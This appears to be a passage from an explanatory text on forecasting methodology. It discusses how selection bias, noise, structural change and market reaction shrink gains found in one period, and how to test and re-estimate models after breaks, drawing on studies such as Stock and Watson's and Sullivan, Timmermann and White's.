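In 2022 the hydrologists Hongren Shen, Bryan Tolson and Juliane Mai compared 50 ways of splitting the record for 463 US river catchments, using two models that turn weather data into river flow. They judged each split by how well the resulting models performed in a further test period. Calibrating on older data and validating on newer data gave worse results in every analysis. The most robust approach was to calibrate on all available data and skip validation.

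Calibration in that study means setting the coefficients of a fixed model, so the loss came from using coefficients estimated without the most recent data. A frozen-choice test avoids most of this loss because it keeps re-estimating the coefficients. But the same reasoning applies to the structure once the test is over. An analyst who still uses the 2014 partition at the end of 2024 is ignoring ten years of evidence about which partition is best.

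### Choosing again before deployment

The analyst should therefore usually apply the same selection rule to all the data before using the model, unless there is good reason to think that the older years no longer apply. With ten candidates and a true gain of 0.015, the rule picks the right partition 89% of the time using 15 years of data, compared with 57% using five.

If the rule picks the same partition when rerun on all 15 years, the held-out result still applies. If it picks a different partition, the earlier test measured a different structure, and no unused years remain to test the new one. The new partition's average over the 15 years has selection bias because the same years were used to choose it. Only a test of the frozen rule can show in advance how well this kind of updating works.

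Roshka's blocks show how this might turn out. Over all 15 years, the equivalent of the four-of-five rule is 12 wins. Of the seven blocks that Roshka chose on the early data, four meet this standard:

| Block | Years won of 15 | Average gain over 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and healthcare | 15 | +0.032 |
| Technology | 14 | +0.012 |
| Diversified | 13 | +0.015 |
| Macroeconomic and institutional | 13 | +0.003 |
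| Industrials and energy | 11 | +0.003 |
| Industrials | 10 | +0.002 |
| Financials | 9 | +0.002 |

If the merged technology and healthcare block again takes precedence over technology alone, the result is the three-block partition of the exploratory analysis. Financials, industrials and energy would go back to the global model. This would hardly affect accuracy, since those firms contributed only 0.003 of the 0.050 gain in 2015–2024. But dropping their blocks would be a new choice, so the first fair test of it would need data from after 2024.

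## When does a gain found in one period survive in a later one?

A gain is more likely to survive if it was large relative to its noise and if the relationship behind it stays stable. The analyst can measure the gain against its noise in advance, but can't measure whether the relationship will stay stable. In large collections of economic forecasts and trading strategies, many gains halved or disappeared in later data, and selection bias accounts for only part of the loss.

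### Four reasons for a smaller gain

A structure's true gain can itself change, so the difference between an early measured gain and a later one has four parts:

early gain − later gain = selection bias + ordinary noise + change in the process + reaction

Selection bias affects only the early gain. Ordinary noise is the remaining luck in both periods, and it can raise or lower the later gain. A change in the process lowers the true gain, and would have done so even if nobody had noticed the pattern. Reaction lowers the true gain because people learn of the pattern and act on it, for example by buying a share as soon as a known signal predicts a rise. Indiana University's teaching page *Future work on statistical significance* lists a similar split into market changes, overfitting and randomness as a task for future research.

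Suppose a partition gained 0.030 a year in 2010–2014 and 0.016 a year in 2015–2024, and yearly noise is 0.02. Any one of the four parts could explain the whole fall of 0.014:

- Selection bias: the analyst chose the best of ten partitions, all with a true gain of 0.016 throughout. The winner's five-year average exceeds its true gain by 1.54 × 0.009 = 0.014 on average.
- Ordinary noise: the analyst named one partition in advance, and its true gain was 0.021 throughout. It was lucky by 0.009 in the first period and unlucky by 0.005 in the second. A fall at least this large happens by chance about one time in ten.
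- Change in the process: the true gain dropped from 0.030 to 0.016 at the end of 2014 because the groups became more alike.
- Reaction: the true gain stayed at 0.030 until someone published the pattern at the end of 2019, and then fell to 0.002.

More data could help distinguish between these explanations, and the table shows the gain to expect under each. The second column is for similar series that were not used to choose the structure, such as other firms in the same sectors.

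| Only cause of the fall | Similar series, 2010–2014 | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 | After 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection bias | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Ordinary noise | 0.021 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.021 |
| Change in the process | 0.030 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Reaction | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The cause matters to a forecaster because, as the last column shows, the same two measured gains lead to an expected future gain of anywhere from 0.002 to 0.021.

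The rejected candidates can also help explain why the winner's gain fell in the later period. If selection bias is the only cause, the average gain across all candidates stays the same, because the rejected candidates' scores rise as the winner's falls. A change in the process being forecast will often move that average. To test whether the gain fell because people reacted to the pattern, the analyst can check whether the fall began when the pattern became known and whether it was smaller where acting on the pattern is expensive.

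A single partition rarely provides enough data to show when a gain survives. The difference between two five-year averages has a standard deviation of 0.013, almost as large as the fall to be explained. Researchers have therefore compared hundreds of predictors at once to average out much of the noise.

### Forecasting gains in two successive periods

Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, collected up to 43 series for each of seven countries and used one series at a time to forecast inflation or output growth. The benchmark was an autoregression, which uses only the past values of the variable it forecasts. They re-estimated every model each quarter and compared squared errors in 1971–1984 and 1985–1999, without selecting the best models from the first period.

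The table covers 211 forecasts, made four quarters ahead, that used asset prices such as interest rates, share prices and exchange rates.

| Beat the benchmark in | Inflation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Both periods | 6% | 10% |
| 1971–1984 only | 18% | 21% |
| 1985–1999 only | 29% | 16% |
| Neither period | 46% | 53% |

Success in the first period barely predicted success in the second. About a quarter of the inflation forecasts that beat the benchmark in the first period beat it again in the second, compared with 39% of those that had failed to beat it in the first. For output, the rates were 32% and 23%, respectively. The best-known predictor of US output was the term spread, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Forecasts based on it had a squared error 0.48 times the benchmark's in the first period and 2.51 times in the second.

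Worthless predictors could produce the same pattern, because their wins would be luck. To check this, Stock and Watson estimated 788 relationships on the full record and simulated data in which each stayed constant. They then measured how much each forecast's error, relative to the benchmark's, changed between the two periods. The middle half of these changes spanned 0.12 in the simulation and 0.34 in the real data. Since variance is proportional to the square of this range, ordinary noise accounts for roughly an eighth of the variance in the real changes. That share is probably too low, because the simulation used normally distributed shocks and real economies have more extreme ones, but most of the instability still seems to have been real.

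Significance over the whole record did not identify the stable predictors either. In tests at the 5% level, 40% of all predictors helped to explain inflation, but only 9% beat the benchmark in both periods at the two-quarter horizon. This qualifies Inoue and Kilian's case for full-sample tests, because such a test can correctly detect a relationship that existed for part of the record and has since disappeared.

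#### Averaging instead of choosing

Averages of these unreliable forecasts were much more reliable. Stock and Watson dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and averaged the rest. For consumer price inflation, the average across all predictors beat the benchmark in 41 of 42 combinations of country, horizon and period, and tied in the other. The size of the gains still changed between periods. For US industrial production eight quarters ahead, an average of forecasts based on asset prices had a squared error 45% below the benchmark's in the first period and 10% below it in the second.

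Averaging forecasts avoids selection bias because it does not pick a winner. It works better when the predictors fail at different times. When Stock and Watson added one common predictor to all the models for a given target, averaging worked less well, probably because the models then failed together. Likewise, averaging several partitions that all contain the same technology block will not protect the forecast if that block stops helping.

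### The best trading rule of ninety years

In *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1999) started from an earlier study of 26 rules for trading US shares, which used data up to 1986. They expanded the list to 7,846 rules, picked the one with the highest average return on the Dow Jones index from 1897 to 1986, and followed it for the next ten years.

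The winning rule was to buy the index when it closed above its average of the last five days and bet against it when it closed below. This earned 17.2% a year over the century but only 2.8% a year in 1987–1996, which implies about 19% a year before 1987. The 1987–1996 return was not significantly above zero (p = 0.322).

Selection bias cannot explain all of the earlier return. The p-value implies a standard error of about 6 percentage points for a ten-year average, or about 2 points for a ninety-year one. The best of 7,846 independent worthless rules would return about 7.6 points by chance, which is 3.8 standard errors above zero. Many of the rules resemble each other, so the real bias was smaller. The true return before 1987 was therefore at least 11% a year.

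The true return probably fell in the later period, but one decade of data is too little to prove it. If the bias is the full 7.6 points, the remaining drop is about 8 points, or 1.3 times the standard error of the difference between the periods. If the bias is half that, the remaining drop is about 12 points, or 1.9 standard errors.

Sullivan and colleagues consider three explanations. The later decade may have been unusual because of the crash of October 1987, but their results were similar when they excluded that year. Traders may have searched many more than 7,846 rules, which would make the correction too weak. Or markets may have become more efficient as trading became cheaper, an explanation they find consistent with the evidence.

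Part of the early gain may never have been available to traders. The rule traded at the same closing price that produced its signal. In their own tests with every trade delayed by one day, the best rule over the century earned 7.8% a year instead of 17.2%. Some of the difference may come from outdated prices of rarely traded shares in the index. That part would have faded as trading became more frequent, even if no one had discovered the rule.

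They also ran a new search on the later data, using S&P 500 futures from 1984 to 1996. The best of the 7,846 rules earned almost 10% a year. Its p-value was 0.04 when tested on its own and 0.90 after correcting for the search. Anyone who saw only the first p-value might have concluded that trading rules still worked, but finding a new best rule in later data is not evidence that the old gain survived.

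### Before and after publication

The publication date of an academic paper can be used to study how investors react to its findings. In 2016, David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff did this for 97 published variables that predict which shares will do better than others. For each variable, they measured the return from buying the shares it favoured and betting against the rest. They compared returns during the years the original researchers studied, between the end of those data and publication, and after publication.

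McLean and Pontiff found that returns on portfolios built from published predictors were 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. Selection bias should appear in full as soon as the original data end, so they treat 26% as an upper limit on its effect. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learned of the predictors from the papers. Consistent with this, returns after publication were higher in portfolios of shares that are harder to trade.

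That split is valid only if nothing else changed between the gap and the years after publication. Those years always come later, so a general improvement in market efficiency would also lower returns in them.

Andrew Chen, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Tom Zimmermann compared a set of published return predictors with unpublished ones. They searched about 29,000 accounting ratios for ones that seemed to predict returns, then tracked those ratios beyond the period used to find them. The mined predictors kept 51% of their original return and the published ones kept 53%, so peer review and economic reasoning did very little to make the returns last.

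The similar losses make it unlikely that publication itself caused most of the decline. However, professional investors may have searched the same ratios without publishing their results, in which case investors' reaction also weakened the mined predictors. By the shrinkage formula given earlier, selection bias alone could explain a loss of half if the true gains varied across ratios about as much as the noise did. The three causes may also have acted together.

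*Why and how systematic strategies decay* looks for features that predict the fall in a strategy's Sharpe ratio, which is the strategy's average return above a safe interest rate divided by its volatility. The year of publication alone explained 30% of the variance in the fall. The fall grew by 5 percentage points with each later year of publication. Investors may have become quicker to use new research, but the pattern also fits selection bias, because later researchers had searched the same data more often. The other important features, such as the number of operations needed to calculate a signal, relate directly to overfitting, which suggests that investors' reaction isn't the whole explanation.

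#### Predicting the stock market as a whole

Forecasts of the equity premium, the stock market's return above a safe interest rate, have held up poorly. Welch and Goyal, in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (2008), found that the variables proposed by then had predicted it badly for 30 years and would not have helped an investor.

In *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) tested 29 variables from 26 later papers, along with the original 17, on data up to the end of 2021. More than a third of the newer variables were no longer significant, even when fitted to the whole sample. Half of the rest forecast poorly out of sample, which leaves at most about ten of the 29.

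This is a lenient test, because the samples include the years in which the original researchers found each variable. A variable with a t-statistic of 2.5 over 40 years and no effect in the next ten would still have a significant t-statistic over all 50 years, 2.5 × √(40/50) = 2.24. It would take about 25 years with no effect to bring it below 1.96. To catch such cases, an earlier version of the study, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II* by Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, also checks whether the coefficients are similar in the two halves of the sample.

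### Settings frozen at the end of 1999

Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, applied the frozen-choice design to US unemployment, using neural networks and 130 economic series to forecast the next month's change. They chose the networks' settings, such as the number of layers and the penalty on large coefficients, based on forecast accuracy in 1980–1999. They then kept those settings fixed and tested them on 2000–2024, re-estimating the coefficients every month.

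The networks forecast quantiles instead of averages. The 90% quantile is the value that the change in unemployment should stay below nine times out of ten. The scoring penalty for an outcome above this forecast is nine times the penalty for one equally far below it. Every month, the benchmark uses the same quantile of past changes as its forecast and does not use the 130 series.

Chi and colleagues reduced thousands of combinations of settings to 11 levels of complexity, from 0 (a constant forecast) to 1 (no penalty). For six quantiles, the table shows the reduction in loss in each period from using the level that did best in 1980–1999. The fourth column is the 1980–1999 reduction divided by its standard error.

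| Quantile | Complexity chosen | Reduction, 1980–1999 | In standard errors | Reduction, 2000–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| 25% | 0.1 | 5.5% | 1.3 | 1.8% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 5.6% | 1.3 | 4.7% |
| 75% | 0.3 | 15.2% | 2.8 | 11.8% |
| 90% | 0.3 | 19.5% | 2.8 | 25.1% |
| 95% | 0.1 | 19.9% | 2.8 | 17.4% |

The three gains that were large relative to their noise mostly survived, and one of them grew. Two of the three weaker gains nearly disappeared. Selection bias would produce this pattern, because luck accounts for a larger share of a weaker gain. But the six quantiles are not independent tests, and the later gains are also uncertain. Even the 75% quantile's later reduction was only 1.3 standard errors from zero.

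The warning against complex models survived as well. Networks without a penalty did worse than the benchmark at every quantile in both periods.

Chi and colleagues expect little difference between the two periods if there are not too many possible settings and the economy does not change much. They had 20 years of monthly forecasts for choosing among 11 levels, far more than Roshka's five years for ten blocks. The frozen setting is also very general. A penalty that prevents overfitting can remain useful when individual predictors lose their value, because the network re-estimates each one's weight. By contrast, Stock and Watson's models each depended on a single predictor. Chi and colleagues used revised data, however, so nobody could have made quite the same later forecasts at the time.

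Roshka's frozen partition also kept most of its gain, which fell from 0.064 to 0.050 in the later period. Both studies are encouraging for frozen structures, but two cases are too few to show how often such gains survive.

### Testing whether a gain has changed

Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi's fluctuation test, from 2010, can detect a gain that appeared and then vanished. For every run of m consecutive dates, it computes a Diebold–Mariano statistic:

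F = √m · (average difference over m dates) / σ̂

Here σ̂ is the standard deviation of the differences in loss, estimated from the whole test period and adjusted for dependence. The test uses the F with the largest absolute value, so it needs a stricter threshold than a test of a single F. If m is half of the test period, the 5% threshold is about 2.78 instead of 1.96.

Suppose a partition gains an average of 0.04 per quarter for 20 quarters and then loses an average of 0.04 per quarter for the next 20, with quarterly noise that has a standard deviation of 0.04. The standard deviation over all 40 quarters is about 0.057, because it includes the reversal as well as the noise. Over the first 20 quarters, F = √20 × 0.04/0.057 = 3.1, which exceeds the threshold even though the overall average is zero. This calculation ignores the adjustment for dependence, which would lower F. The path of F also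 shows roughly when the advantage ended.

The analyst has to fix m in advance, for the same reason as the split date. The thresholds are also valid only for a single test on a completed record, so a forecaster who repeats the test every quarter as new data arrive will get too many false alarms.

Giacomini and Rossi's 2009 forecast breakdown test examines one model at a time. It subtracts the model's average squared error in its training window from the squared error of each forecast to get the "surprise loss". If the average squared error is 0.020 in training and the next forecast has a squared error of 0.026, the surprise loss is 0.006. The test divides the average surprise loss by its standard error, and a large positive result means that the model forecasts worse than its past fit suggested.

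Some surprise loss is normal even if nothing has changed, because fitting a model shrinks its training errors. With two coefficients and 20 observations, the average squared error is about 10% below the noise variance in training and about 10% above it on later data. Giacomini and Rossi therefore provide a correction for overfitting.

A breakdown can leave the gain unchanged. If a recession adds 0.006 to the squared errors of both the partition and the global model, both break down but the difference between them stays the same. The analyst therefore needs the fluctuation test to find out whether a partition has stopped helping. The breakdown test can then help locate the problem. The partition's local relationships probably changed if only its errors rose, while the global model improved if only its errors fell.

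### How much old data to use after a break

When a model's coefficients change (a break), a forecaster can recover by re-estimating them, but how quickly depends on the training window. Using only post-break data avoids outdated information but leaves few observations. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that including some pre-break data is often better.

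For a model with one predictor, under simplifying assumptions that include independent normal data, imperfect coefficients add this much to the expected squared forecast error:

ω²(β₁ − β₂)² · v₁(v₁ + 2) / [v(v + 2)] + σ² / (v − 2)

The coefficient was β₁ before the break and is β₂ after it. The window has v observations, v₁ of them from before the break. The predictor has variance ω² and the noise has variance σ². The first term is the error from using outdated data, and the second is the error from having too few observations.

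The table gives the total when both variances are 1.

| Observations from before the break | Small break (0.3), 10 observations since | Large break (0.6), 10 since | Small break, 40 since |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 0.080 | 0.154 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 0.077 | 0.201 | 0.028 |
| 40 | 0.079 | 0.253 | 0.036 |

Adding 20 observations from before a recent break reduces the extra error by more than a third if the break was small, but adding even ten increases it if the break was large. Once 40 observations have arrived since the break, the older data hardly help in either case.

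In practice the forecaster doesn't know the size or date of the break, and small breaks are the hardest to detect. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest choosing the window that has forecast best recently, or averaging forecasts from windows of different lengths. They expect a single chosen window to work well when the break is large and clear, and averaging to work better when it is small.

A local model has fewer observations after a break than the global model, so it may need to keep more of the old data. Using the same window for both models can therefore favour one of them and affect the measured gain. Roshka's European gain varied from 0.008 to 0.044 with the window length, and this may explain part of that variation.

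Change can also be gradual. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (Djogbenou, 2026) studies this case for models that first compress many series into a few common patterns, as Roshka's second stage does. A longer window makes the estimates less noisy but more outdated. The method first makes a forecast from a long window, using a regression that lets the coefficients drift. It then picks the shorter window whose ordinary forecast comes closest to that one. It has to allow for errors in the patterns as well as in the coefficients, because both are estimated from the same window. In simulations, the method reduced forecast errors substantially.

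Whichever method the analyst uses belongs to the frozen choice.

### Conditions that help a gain last

The evidence is strongest that a gain will survive when it is large relative to its noise. Selection bias inflates such gains proportionally less, other things equal, so they should shrink less in a later period, and the unemployment forecasts fit this pattern. But a gain that was not due to luck can still disappear. The five-day trading rule's return was more than nine standard errors above zero over ninety years, and most of it was gone in the next ten.

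A shorter list of candidates also provably reduces selection bias. It is less clear whether this makes gains last longer in practice, because none of these studies varied only the number of candidates. Recently published strategies decay faster, which is consistent with a longer search but has other explanations. The amount of data per candidate matters too, and Chi and colleagues had plenty of data for each.

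Almost by definition, a partition's gain can last only if the differences between its groups are stable. It is plausible, but not certain, that an analyst can recognise such differences in advance. Stock and Watson's predictors had sound economic reasons behind them, but those reasons did not show which predictors would keep working. Groups of firms may be more stable than relationships between interest rates and output, since a firm seldom changes its line of business, but the studies of predictors don't test this.

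Re-estimating the coefficients plausibly helps, as the theory of training windows explains, but it is clearly not enough. Stock and Watson re-estimated their models every quarter, and most early gains still did not carry over to the later period. Re-estimation can adjust the weight on a variable but can't replace one that no longer contains useful information.

There is good evidence that returns from trading on a pattern fall after the pattern is published, but researchers disagree about how much of the fall comes from investors trading on it. Forecasts of firms' investment are plausibly less exposed to this effect, because a firm has little reason to change its spending when someone learns to predict it, but this is untested. Trading the firm's shares on such a forecast might still remove the trading profit without making the investment harder to predict.
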